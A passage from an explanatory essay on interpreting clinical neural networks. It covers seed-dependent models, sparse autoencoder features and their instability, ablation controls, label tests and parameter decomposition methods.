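Neither unit stands for a diagnosis here. A value of −0.5 in u₁ is compatible with either sepsis or kidney injury, and u₂ only distinguishes between the two. The values themselves are also arbitrary, because recovery depends only on the angles between the three directions. Rotating all three directions by the same angle changes u₁ and u₂ for every patient but leaves every recovered diagnosis the same.

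Braun and colleagues conclude that, in general, a network's mechanisms do not map neatly onto its individual units. They grant that a unit-by-unit description of a network is perfectly accurate, but they object that it is needlessly long and that its parts are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things.

### Retraining a kidney-injury model

Hand-built examples show what is possible, but not how much trained clinical models vary. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that were not used in training. People usually treat such models as interchangeable, although they can behave differently on data from other sources.

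One case in the paper's 2020 version is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from health records. The researchers used the records of 703,782 patients and trained 15 models, combining three designs of recurrent network (one that processes a record step by step) with five random seeds each. A random seed sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test records, the models had similar normalized PRAUC scores, from 34.59 to 36.61. PRAUC combines the share of cases that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and higher is better.

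The researchers then altered the test records in ways that should matter little to a patient's kidneys. In one version they shifted the time of day, and in another they also changed which laboratory tests the record contained. For the period from midnight to 6 am, the spread between the models was 1.21 points on the original records, 1.64 after the time shift, and 1.96 after both changes, a total increase of about 60% from a small base.

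Average scores can hide larger differences between patients. D'Amour and colleagues took two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) that differed only in their random seed, and counted how often changing the hour or the laboratory orders flipped a prediction of kidney injury, in either direction. Both models flipped some predictions, but mostly for different patients or at different points in a patient's stay. Which patients these changes affect therefore depends partly on the random seed.

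The experiment measured only predictions, but it still bears on the hidden units, because permutation and rescaling don't change the prediction for any input. If two models respond differently to the same altered record, they can't be relabelled copies of each other. They resemble networks A and B, which agree on ordinary records but give different predictions on strange ones. The altered inputs also matter for what the models might refer to, since the hour of a test and the choice of tests reflect clinicians' judgement as well as the patient's body. Two models with nearly equal scores may differ in how much they rely on signs of that judgement and how much on signs of the patient's condition. We don't know how much their hidden quantities differ, because a large change inside a network can have a small effect on its predictions, or the reverse.

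### Duede's argument from retraining

Duede uses this kind of variation to argue that single units have no specifiable content. He starts from a strong version of distributed representation, in which every weight on every unit contributes to computing every content. Changing one weight then changes the representation of everything, much as changing a sound wave at one moment changes the strengths of all the pure tones that make it up.

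Adding or removing one training example changes a network's weights, as does training for longer, adjusting the step size, adding a layer, or running the same training again. Each unit then contributes differently to everything the network represents. Duede concludes that whatever a unit seems to stand for is highly contingent, perhaps arbitrary, and that we have no good reason to expect it to encode anything definite. He adds that even Hinton allowed that units "may have no particular meaning as individuals".

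In reply to the obvious objection that brains are distributed too and still represent things, Duede agrees that they do, but says we don't know this from reading neurons. People make their representations explicit by speaking and acting, and a network's hidden layers don't provide that kind of evidence. He thinks that even if we found that a neuron or a unit correlates with something in the world, the correlation would not settle what it represents.

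The argument is convincing as a warning against carrying labels from one network to another. If someone establishes that unit 40 of a hospital's model tracks kidney function, retraining the model on next month's records may make the label false. The sensitivity of training that Stein and Raidl describe is a reason to expect this. Researchers also find that the features sparse autoencoders extract from activations vary with the random seed. If labels change this easily, a mapping from units to referents isn't stable enough to be well posed.

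It is less convincing as an argument that units in a particular trained network lack content. The code B01AC06 stands for low-dose aspirin, and the committee that assigned it could have chosen another code. The code's meaning is contingent, yet in records that use the system it is perfectly definite. A unit could similarly stand for kidney function in one network even though training might have given the job to another unit, or to none. The comparison has a weakness, because codes get their meaning from a convention, and no convention covers hidden units. But that is a reason to ask what else could give a unit its content, which retraining alone does not answer. (Whether one fixed network can support rival explanations is a separate question.)

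The premise that every unit takes part in every content is also stronger than the general fact that networks use distributed representations. In the family-tree network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in 1986, some units came to serve recognisable and fairly separate functions. We have to examine a clinical network to find out whether it is closer to that or to the fully distributed extreme. Duede's claim is about what we have good reason to believe before anyone has done so, and it holds up better when read that way.

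### How far a function determines its weights

People commonly reply to arguments from variation that much of the variation is only relabelling. If retraining only reordered and rescaled the units, a mapping could survive with a change of names, as a map survives a change from miles to kilometres. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) shows that any result of permuting and then rescaling can also be reached by rescaling first and then permuting. The reply still needs some assurance that the same function can't arise in other ways.

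Several theorems show that, for some networks, permuting the nodes and rescaling the weights are the only changes that leave the function the same on all inputs. Phuong and Lampert proved in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2019) that such ReLU networks exist, and *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) restates the result for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. The theorem does not establish that a network taken from a hospital is one of them.

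Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed how to recover the weights by choosing inputs and observing only the outputs. Their method relies on the bends that ReLU puts into a function:

- A unit switches on where its weighted sum (plus bias) crosses zero, and the slope of the output usually changes there. For a first-layer unit with two inputs, these switching points form a straight line.
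- The equation of the line gives the unit's incoming weights, up to a multiplier. Later measurements settle the multiplier's sign, and its size is the harmless choice of scale.
- The line for a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses the line of an earlier unit. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two.

With more than two inputs, the lines become surfaces, but the steps are the same. The theorem assumes that every crossing from one region to the next changes the output's formula and that the switching surfaces of connected units intersect. It also excludes a negligible set of exceptional networks.

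In experiments on small networks, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, and the second layer of those with two, to very high accuracy. Some networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits, some were trained to memorise 1,000 random points, and some were untrained. The method sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights, some of which no method could have recovered. For example, if a later unit is off whenever an earlier one is on, slightly changing the weight between them does not affect the output. Choosing weights at random would sometimes produce a network with extra ambiguities of this sort.

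The method would tell troponin network A from network B. Network A bends along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and network B along x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂. But to see the bends, an experimenter has to supply inputs on both sides of each line, such as x₁ = −0.5, or minus half a test order. Real patients supply only three input points, and the two networks give the same output at all three. Rolnick and Körding note that recovering a network is hard in general when the experimenter can't choose the inputs and has only examples drawn from a fixed distribution.

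The reply therefore deals with permutation and rescaling, but not with the possibility that networks compute different hidden quantities. The theorems start from a function defined on all inputs, including impossible ones, whereas training fits a function only to the records that exist. Many functions fit those records about equally well, as the kidney-injury models illustrate, and each can have its own hidden units. The theorems also cover only a limited class of networks. They do not cover transformers such as FlatASCEND and Curiosity-0826-4B, because the step that combines information from different positions in a record is not piecewise linear.

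Even when recovery works, it returns only the weights, which a hospital that owns its model can already read from a file. Knowing the weights doesn't settle whether x₁ + x₂ in network B stands for a doctor's level of concern, an amount of evidence, or nothing beyond the sum.

A better reply for networks like B is to look for the referent in directions rather than single units. The direction (h₂ − h₁)/2 in B matches the high result on every possible record, just as h₂ does in A, and it has the same effect on the score. For a patient with a normal result, changing the activations in B from (1, 1) to (0, 2) raises this direction from 0 to 1 and leaves (h₁ + h₂)/2 unchanged. The risk rises from 12% to 73%, exactly as it does when h₂ is set to 1 in A. A mapping that allows directions as vehicles can therefore assign "high troponin result" to both networks. It can also identify B's first unit with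 the direction h₁ − h₂ in A, which is 1 when the test was ordered and the result was normal. Allowing directions makes the two networks comparable, but it also gives each of them many more candidate parts.

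## Reading meanings out of a network's activations

Once directions count as vehicles, even a layer with two units has infinitely many of them, so researchers need a way to choose which to examine. They can start from a meaning, such as sepsis, and search for a direction that tracks it. Or they can train a second network to generate candidate directions, then work out what each one might mean.

### Linear probes

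A linear probe is a small regression that takes a network's activations as its inputs. To look for sepsis, a researcher runs many records through the trained network, saves one layer's activations h₁, h₂, … for each patient, and fits a score a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + c that separates patients with a sepsis diagnosis from patients without one, while the network's weights stay fixed. If the score also works on new patients, sepsis is linearly decodable from that layer, and the coefficients a₁, a₂, … give its direction. In network B, whose two units mix the ordering of a troponin test with its result, a probe for a high result would find the coefficients −0.5 and 0.5, which give the direction (h₂ − h₁)/2.

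A probe can decode information that the network doesn't use. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to network A that copies the patient's sex, and give it a weight of 0 in the score. A probe can read sex from the hidden layer without error, but changing the third unit never changes the predicted risk. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, which is one of the three conditions that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets for representation.

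Trained networks have few weights of exactly zero, so it is harder to tell whether they use a given property. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. A common test keeps a network's trained layers and fits a new output layer to predict the patient's race. Glocker and colleagues concluded that success on this test alone can't establish that race influences the disease predictions, and they combined it with other checks. For example, they resampled the test patients to correct for differences between groups in population and disease rates, which removed part of the gap in error rates.

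Probes also need a baseline. The network computes its activations from the record, so a probe mostly decodes information that could be decoded from the record directly. For a fair comparison, researchers can fit the same kind of regression to the record's entries and measure how much the activations add.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought of and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The method assumes that layers use superposition and that only a few features are active at a time. The version that most of the clinical studies use works in four steps:

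1. The encoder multiplies the activations h by a table of weights and adds biases, which gives a score for every feature in the dictionary. There are usually several times as many features as units.
2. Top-K selection keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ.
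4. The loss is the squared difference between h and ĥ, and gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce it.

In symbols, ĥ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec, and the loss is ‖h − ĥ‖². Neither formula has a term for diseases or outcomes. A person or a language model labels a feature afterwards by looking at the records where its value is highest and describing what they have in common.

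The earlier example of three diagnoses in two units shows how this can succeed and how it can fail. Heart attack has the direction (1, 0), sepsis has (−0.5, 0.87) and kidney injury has (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned these three directions and keeps one feature at a time. A patient with sepsis gets scores of −0.5 for heart attack, 1 for sepsis and −0.5 for kidney injury. The autoencoder keeps the sepsis score and reconstructs the activations perfectly.

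A patient with both sepsis and kidney injury has activations (−1, 0) and scores of −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Keeping only one of the two diagnoses gives a loss of about 0.75. A fourth feature with the direction (−1, 0) would reduce that loss to zero. If many patients have both conditions, training will favour such a feature, and a clinician would reasonably label it "sepsis with kidney injury". But the first network represents the two diagnoses separately, and the combined feature exists because the combination is common and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time.

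### From single tokens to clinical patterns

FlatASCEND, the small model of coded records, is a good place to try the method on clinical data because its tokens are few and readable. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained autoencoders at ten points in the model, from layer 0, where the tokens enter, to layer 9, just before the output. Each autoencoder rewrote 384 activations as 3,072 features, of which 16 could be active at a time. They trained separate autoencoders on outpatient records (the INSPECT data set) and on hospital records that include intensive care (MIMIC-IV).

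On INSPECT, the features changed greatly with depth:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single type of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this as a progression from tokens to clinical concepts. The layer-0 figures are expected, because the model has barely begun to combine the entries. The layer-6 figures are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to 30 types of token could stand for something abstract, such as an infection that affects many tests, or it could be a mixture with no good description. At layer 6, 92.2% of the features had more than half of their activations within one category, which counts against their being random mixtures. But the categories are as broad as "laboratory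 tests" or "medications", and Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge that staying within one is a much weaker property than standing for a single concept.

Feature 2187, from layer 6 of the MIMIC-IV model, responds most to troponin results in the highest of the five ranges, which account for 30% of its activations. It also responds to high white-cell counts (leukocytosis) and to electrolyte replacement. Sainsbury and colleagues label it "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis". It was the strongest single predictor of death of all the features.

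The label describes the entries that occur with the feature, but the feature could refer to several things. A damaged heart in a patient with an infection could produce both results. So could a doctor's decision to run a full set of tests on someone who looked very ill, and electrolyte replacement is a treatment rather than a finding. The feature could also refer to the patient's risk of dying, since it is associated with death. The example of sepsis and kidney injury suggests that the autoencoder may have merged two directions because the entries often occur together.

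Other features have clearer candidates for what they refer to. Feature 696 responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators, so the obvious candidate is a pattern of care. Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, accounts for 84% of feature 60's activations. But Sainsbury and colleagues chose their examples from features concentrated in one category, so most features in the dictionary are probably harder to interpret.

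### Training the autoencoder again

If the features are parts of FlatASCEND, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too. Sainsbury and colleagues trained three autoencoders on INSPECT, changing only the random seed, and matched their features by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 6, only 21% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in every pair of runs, compared with 42.3% at layer 0.

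This threshold is lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is still far above what chance would produce. Two random directions in 384 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. The recurrence of a fifth of the features therefore needs an explanation, as does the failure of the rest to recur.

The result is more troubling than the variation between retrained networks. When a hospital retrains its model, the units may change roles because the model itself has changed, but here FlatASCEND stayed the same and only the tool used to read it changed. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore advise treating individual features as illustrative rather than stable. The test doesn't settle whether the troponin feature would recur, because that feature comes from the MIMIC-IV dictionaries.

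Larger networks have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. They found the same pattern across three language models and two data sets. Autoencoders that keep features sparse with a penalty instead of top-K selection were more stable. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that their lower figure comes from FlatASCEND's small size and vocabulary, but their use of top-K may also have contributed.

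A larger dictionary does not solve the problem. Leask and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a complete list of the smallest meaningful features in a language model. In one test, they moved features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. In the other test, they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions. Features from the large dictionary were often combinations of features from a smaller one, much as the direction (−1, 0) above combines sepsis and kidney injury. Together, the tests give no natural size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary.

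Defenders of the method can reply that a dictionary can be useful without being unique, just as geographers can divide a country by climate or by watershed and draw an accurate map either way. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend treating a dictionary's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and Al Moubayed suggest choosing whatever size suits the task. This defence is reasonable, but those who adopt it give up the claim that any one dictionary lists the network's own parts.

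A stronger defence is that different dictionaries may have more in common than a comparison of single features shows. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained 450 autoencoders on six networks that process electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Duan took up to 256 of the most active features from each autoencoder and compared them across three seeds. On ECGs from the MIMIC-IV collection, matched features had an average cosine of only 0.293 to 0.378, depending on the network. The spaces spanned by the selected features (all the directions that combining them can produce) overlapped by 0.702 to 0.778. Two unrelated sets of 256 directions in a layer of 768 units would already overlap by about a third. These figures are averages, so they aren't comparable with the 21% of FlatASCEND features that passed a threshold, but they suggest that groups of features are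 better candidates for stable vehicles than single features are.

Extra assumptions may also make the features more stable. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict outcomes from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They required each feature to involve only a few clinical variables and to be active only for limited periods, and they penalised features that mixed variables from different organ systems. When they retrained the full pipeline, matched features had a cosine similarity of 0.724, and 77% of their variables overlapped.

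These rules also account for much of the features' readability. With the time windows and the grouping by organ system, the features scored 91.9% on a measure of how well each one keeps to a single clinical system. Without them, the score fell to 36.9%, but the features identified the inputs that drive the network's predictions about as well as before. A feature's tidy clinical description can therefore come partly from the autoencoder's rules, which have little effect on how well the feature tracks the network.

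### Information lost in the rewriting

To test how much of the network's information the sparse features keep, Sainsbury and colleagues fitted the same simple probe for death to those features, to FlatASCEND's raw activations, and to a count of the tokens in the record. Probes need a baseline like the token count, which does not use the network.

| Records | Period observed | Sparse features (AUC) | Raw activations (AUC) | Token counts (AUC) |
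|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU (208 other hospitals) | first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT | 1 year, for deaths within 3 years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

On MIMIC-IV, FlatASCEND's activations predicted death better than token counts did, so the model had computed something useful from the entries. But the sparse features predicted death worse than token counts did. The INSPECT comparison points the same way, though it is based on only 41 deaths.

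The features looked much better when the probes could use complete hospital stays, reaching an AUC of 0.997 on MIMIC-IV against 0.975 for the raw activations. But a complete record may include orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment, which doctors write when they already expect the patient to die. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore regard those results as contaminated and rely on the 48-hour window instead.

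Sainsbury and colleagues think top-K selection tends to keep the large activations that mark distinct events and drop the small ones that encode amounts. This fits the predictions of length of stay from complete INSPECT records, where the raw activations explained 67% of the variation and the features explained 13%. If the only problem were missing small activations, allowing more features to be active should have helped, but with 128 active features the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. They take this as a sign that features suit events better than amounts, though the simple regression could also have overfitted with so many active features.

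Other clinical networks lost less predictive performance. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to networks that summarise abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory histories, and used the summaries to predict 141 later diagnoses. In held-out patients from the same hospital, replacing the summaries with sparse features left the average AUC at 0.73 for scans, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.71 for laboratory histories and from 0.72 to 0.63 for reports. The loss on MIMIC-IV is therefore not inevitable, but each dictionary has to be checked separately. If a feature list omits what the network uses for its best predictions, it can't be a complete account of what the network's activations stand for.

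### Removing the clotting features

Probes and labels both rely on correlation. One can test whether FlatASCEND uses a feature by removing it and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Sainsbury and colleagues tried this with warfarin, which raises INR, a laboratory measure of how slowly blood clots. This was the clearest drug effect they had found in their earlier simulations.

They selected features whose main tokens were high INR results, set those features to zero, and repeated the simulation for 200 patients. If the model uses these features to connect warfarin with INR, removing them should shrink the effect, giving a negative change. For comparison, they also removed 10 to 20 random feature sets of the same size.

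Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction would have added about 10% error everywhere and hidden the effect of a few features. Three of the four conditions therefore used the original activations, changed only by the difference that removing or weakening the features would make. This reduced the background noise by a factor of about 86.

| Condition | Change from target features | Average change from random sets | Range of random sets |
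|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, difference only | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, difference only | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled reduction | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

None of the targeted effects fell outside the range of the random ones. Sainsbury and colleagues point out that the target features had a larger effect than the average random set in three conditions. In one of those three, however, the effect was in the wrong direction. They call the results suggestive but not significant.

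The last row looks the most promising, but it also shows why the controls matter. If the warfarin effect in this experiment was close to the original +0.052, weakening a random set of features was enough, on average, to cancel it. A researcher who tested only the INR features would have seen a change of −0.140 and might have concluded that those features carry the model's information about warfarin.

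The experiment could hardly have given a positive result, though. A target set that makes no special difference still has a 1 in 11 chance of coming out as the most extreme when compared with ten random sets, and a 1 in 21 chance with 20, which is barely under the usual 5% threshold. The negative result therefore doesn't show that FlatASCEND doesn't use these features.

Yeo and colleagues report more favourable evidence. They removed the features in their dictionary in order of importance to the prediction. The predictions worsened steadily, and faster than when they removed features in random order. They also compared methods for identifying the inputs that matter, by removing each method's highest-ranked inputs and measuring how much the prediction changed. Their method did best on four of the five network designs. On the fifth, STraTS, it scored 0.016, against 0.071 for the best alternative.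 They attribute this to STraTS averaging information across variables, which doesn't suit an autoencoder that requires each variable to keep its own place.

Duan's results support the narrower claim that adjusting features has fewer side effects than adjusting raw units. Duan fixed a readout for each of 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate, and adjusted either features or raw units until the chosen readout had moved by the same amount. Adjusting features disturbed unrelated readouts less in all five networks that qualified for the test. In a network called CSFM, the ratio of unwanted to wanted change was 2.13 with raw units and 0.94 with features. However, only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each network, and the test measured the effect on fitted readouts rather than on a network's own predictions. More formal causal tests have to specify in advance which computation a feature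 should carry out.

### Random directions and random networks

Some features will look meaningful by chance, because a large dictionary has many chances to match any given property. To account for this, Duan compared trained dictionaries with ones built from random directions. For each of the 49 measurements, Duan used training patients to find the best single feature or unit, then tested how well it correlated with that measurement in new patients.

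| Source of the estimate | Average correlation (lowest to highest of the six networks) |
|---|---|
| All 768 activations together | 0.651 to 0.766 |
| All 6,144 sparse features together | 0.536 to 0.677 |
| Best single raw unit | 0.301 to 0.421 |
| Best single sparse feature | 0.265 to 0.342 |
| Best single feature in a random dictionary | 0.190 to 0.290 |

In each of the six networks, the best trained feature beat the best random one, by 0.034 to 0.088, which is good evidence that training the autoencoder finds real structure in the activations. But the best raw unit beat the best trained feature in every network, even though there were eight times as many features to choose from. For these measurements, the autoencoder did not concentrate each clinical quantity in a single feature. The gap between the first row and the rest shows that most of the information was spread across many units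 or features, so a quantity can be easy to decode from a whole layer even when no single unit or feature carries it.

Duan's control randomises the dictionary and leaves the ECG networks unchanged. Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the network instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), they applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about their data. Automated pipelines that describe features and score the descriptions did not reliably distinguish these networks from trained ones.

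An untrained network still transforms its inputs, and those inputs have structure. In a random version of FlatASCEND, each token would still enter as its own list of numbers, so an autoencoder at layer 0 could find features for single tokens. Later layers would mix information from nearby entries, and because hospitals often order troponin tests and white-cell counts together, a feature could end up responding to both. The feature's readable label would then describe a pattern in the records that the network had not learned. Sainsbury and colleagues can't rule this out, because they compared their INR features with random sets from the same trained model, not an untrained one.

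A defender of these features can answer that Heap and colleagues have shown a weakness in the scores rather than in the features. Two networks may get the same average score even though their features do quite different things, and if a feature changes a trained model's predictions in a specific way, that is evidence for the feature that no readability score provides. This answer is fair, but it means that a high readability score is not evidence that a network has learned clinical concepts. A researcher needs to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and report the difference.

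### Testing labels on new patients

Holland and colleagues tested their labels more thoroughly than most. For each feature, they gave a language model the data of 20 patients with high values and 20 with values at or near zero, and asked it to describe in one sentence what set the first group apart. They then mixed 20 held-out patients with high values and 20 with low values, and asked the language model to sort them using only that sentence and the patients' data. They accepted the sentence as a label if the language model sorted at least 75% of the patients correctly, which guessing would rarely achieve.

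By this standard, 88.6% of the features from radiology reports had a good label, as did 52.5% of those from CT scans. The language model labelled the scan features by reading the reports that accompanied the scans, so it could succeed only when radiologists had written down the relevant finding. Feature I76 failed the test, but radiologists who looked at the scans saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. An automatic labeller's failure therefore doesn't prove that a feature has no definite content.

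If a label passes such a test, then in one dictionary, patients with high values of the feature tend to have the findings described. A striking list of top examples can't establish that. But the test compares extremes, so it provides little information about patients with middling values. It also doesn't establish that the network uses the feature, that another dictionary would contain it, or that the feature refers to the illness rather than to the way hospitals record it. For example, feature L121 was labelled as delayed electrical conduction in the heart, and patients with high values were more likely to develop heart failure later. Holland and colleagues suspect it may partly reflect doctors' decisions to order an ECG when they were already worried about the heart.

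Holland and colleagues found 4,463 associations between features and later diagnoses, and 74.3% of them recurred in 17,224 patients at another hospital, a community hospital. They applied the same frozen dictionary to these new patients, which tests whether its features mark something real about patients in general. It doesn't test whether a new dictionary would divide the activations in the same way, which was the question in Paulo and Belrose's experiment with seeds.

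Much of the benefit that people credit to features can also come from their labels. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write explanations of individual predictions. Clinicians and a second language model both preferred explanations based on the features to those based on lists of important inputs, but the clear advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the features' labels. Four clinicians had rated a sample of 30 labels at 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5 on average. That is evidence that the labels made clinical sense, but a fluent language model can write sensible labels whether or not the network computes what they describe.

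Feature I87 in the *Glyph* study has the opposite problem, because it predicts many later diagnoses but nobody knows how to label it. Patients whose CT scans gave high values were more likely to receive 96 of the 141 later diagnoses, and 52 of those associations remained after adjusting for other features and for factors such as age and smoking. Blanking out parts of 15 scans showed that the feature depends mainly on the liver, the spleen, the veins that serve them, and the upper bowel. High values were often linked to earlier gallbladder removal, but that did not explain the associations with later diagnoses. Holland and colleagues say the network may have picked up an imaging pattern that doctors have not yet described. They also warn that some of their features seem to combine several findings, and that they can't tell whether the mixing happens in the network, in the autoencoder, or in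 the patients.

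## Reading meanings out of the weights themselves

A sparse autoencoder describes activations, the values a network computes for one patient. The weights determine how the network computes with those values. In network B, the direction (h₂ − h₁)/2 encodes a high troponin result, but knowing this does not explain how the first layer produces that direction or how the direction affects the score. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) says that activations represent information, while weights read it, transform it and write new information.

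A single weight is a poor candidate for carrying meaning, because rescaling can change it without changing any prediction. Larger pieces of the weights may be better candidates. Braun and colleagues argue that gradient descent stores whatever a network learns in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for its mechanisms. If a network has learned that the sky is blue, that knowledge may involve many units in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that it corresponds to one pattern of weights, which parameter decomposition tries to find. Changing that pattern changes the output when the network uses the fact, but setting it to zero should make no difference when the network doesn't.

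### Splitting a 2×2 matrix

The recent versions of the method build these patterns from rank-one parts. A rank-one part is a table of weights made from two lists of numbers, u and v. Its entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ, and the usual notation for the whole table is u vᵀ. The part multiplies each incoming number by the matching entry of v, adds up the products, and outputs the total multiplied by u. So v determines what the part reads and u determines what it writes. A decomposition expresses a weight matrix W as a sum of such parts:

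W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The first layer of network B computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ from the troponin order (x₁) and the high result (x₂). Its weight matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Here are three ways to split it into two parts, with the number of parts whose removal would change the patient's predicted risk:

| Split | One part | Other part | Parts needed, normal result | Parts needed, high result |
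|---|---|---|---|---|
| By input | reads x₁, writes (1, 1) | reads x₂, writes (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| By unit | reads x₁ − x₂, writes (1, 0) | reads x₁ + x₂, writes (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| By test result | reads x₁ − x₂, writes (1, 1) | reads x₂, writes (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |

In the split by test result, one part has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and the other has (0, 0) and (0, 2). The two parts add up to W, as they do in the other two splits. Infinitely many other splits also add up to W, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than the sum.

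### The four demands

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for decomposing a network's weights into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. For any one input, as few parts as possible should matter, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output.

Requiring few parts favours the split by test result, which needs only one part for each tested patient. That choice depends on the records as well as the weights. If the record (0, 1) were possible, a patient with it would need both parts of that split but only one part of the split by input.

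Simplicity matters because leaving W whole would also require only one part per patient, without decomposing anything. A rank-one part is simple in one sense, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that it could still serve two unrelated functions on different inputs. They therefore added a penalty that is slightly larger for one part in constant use than for two parts that divide that use between them.

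The strictest requirement is that unnecessary parts can be removed in any combination without changing the prediction. Suppose we add two parts to the split by test result, one that reads x₁ and writes (5, 0) and one that reads x₁ and writes (−5, 0). They cancel, so the sum is still W, and removing both changes nothing. But removing only the part that writes (−5, 0) lowers the predicted risk for a patient with a normal result from 12% to about 0.1%, so we can't call these two parts unnecessary under this requirement.

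This test also rules out decompositions that memorise the data. One could invent a separate part for every patient that reproduces that patient's prediction but has nothing to do with how the network works, then add a leftover part to make the sum correct. Each patient would need only one part, but leaving a few other patients' parts switched on would interfere with the prediction. Parts that pass this test also let researchers combine explanations, because the parts needed for one patient and the parts needed for another should together still give the right output for both.

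A decomposition can have more parts than the matrix has rows. In the earlier example of superposition, two units carried three diagnoses. Two rank-one parts can reproduce that layer's weights, but at least one diagnosis would then depend on both parts, while a decomposition into three parts can give each diagnosis its own.

### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computation. It used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for a given input, kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked parts, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but only when the researchers chose the settings carefully.

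*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) switched to rank-one parts and introduced random removal. A second network predicts each part's causal importance for an input, a number g between 0 and 1. The procedure then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same, so a part with g = 1 stays at full strength and a part with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training pushes g towards zero, so only parts that the network needs should keep a high value.

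Random removals can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the April 2026 version, also searches for the most damaging combination by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent run to raise the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed only the parameters outside the tables that convert words to numbers and back, about 28 million in total. They started with 38,912 rank-one parts, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 parts mattered at each position in a text.

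The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the parts switched on, the loss was 2.72, so the sum of the parts was accurate. Keeping only the parts marked as important raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the original model's loss after 8% to 12% of its training. Those parts alone therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

The decomposition also falls short of the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the predictions changed when an adversary removed supposedly unimportant parts, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The change was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore describes the requirement as only partially satisfied. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete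 robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random interference from parts that hardly matter, but they think their method could do much better.

### Comparison with transcoders

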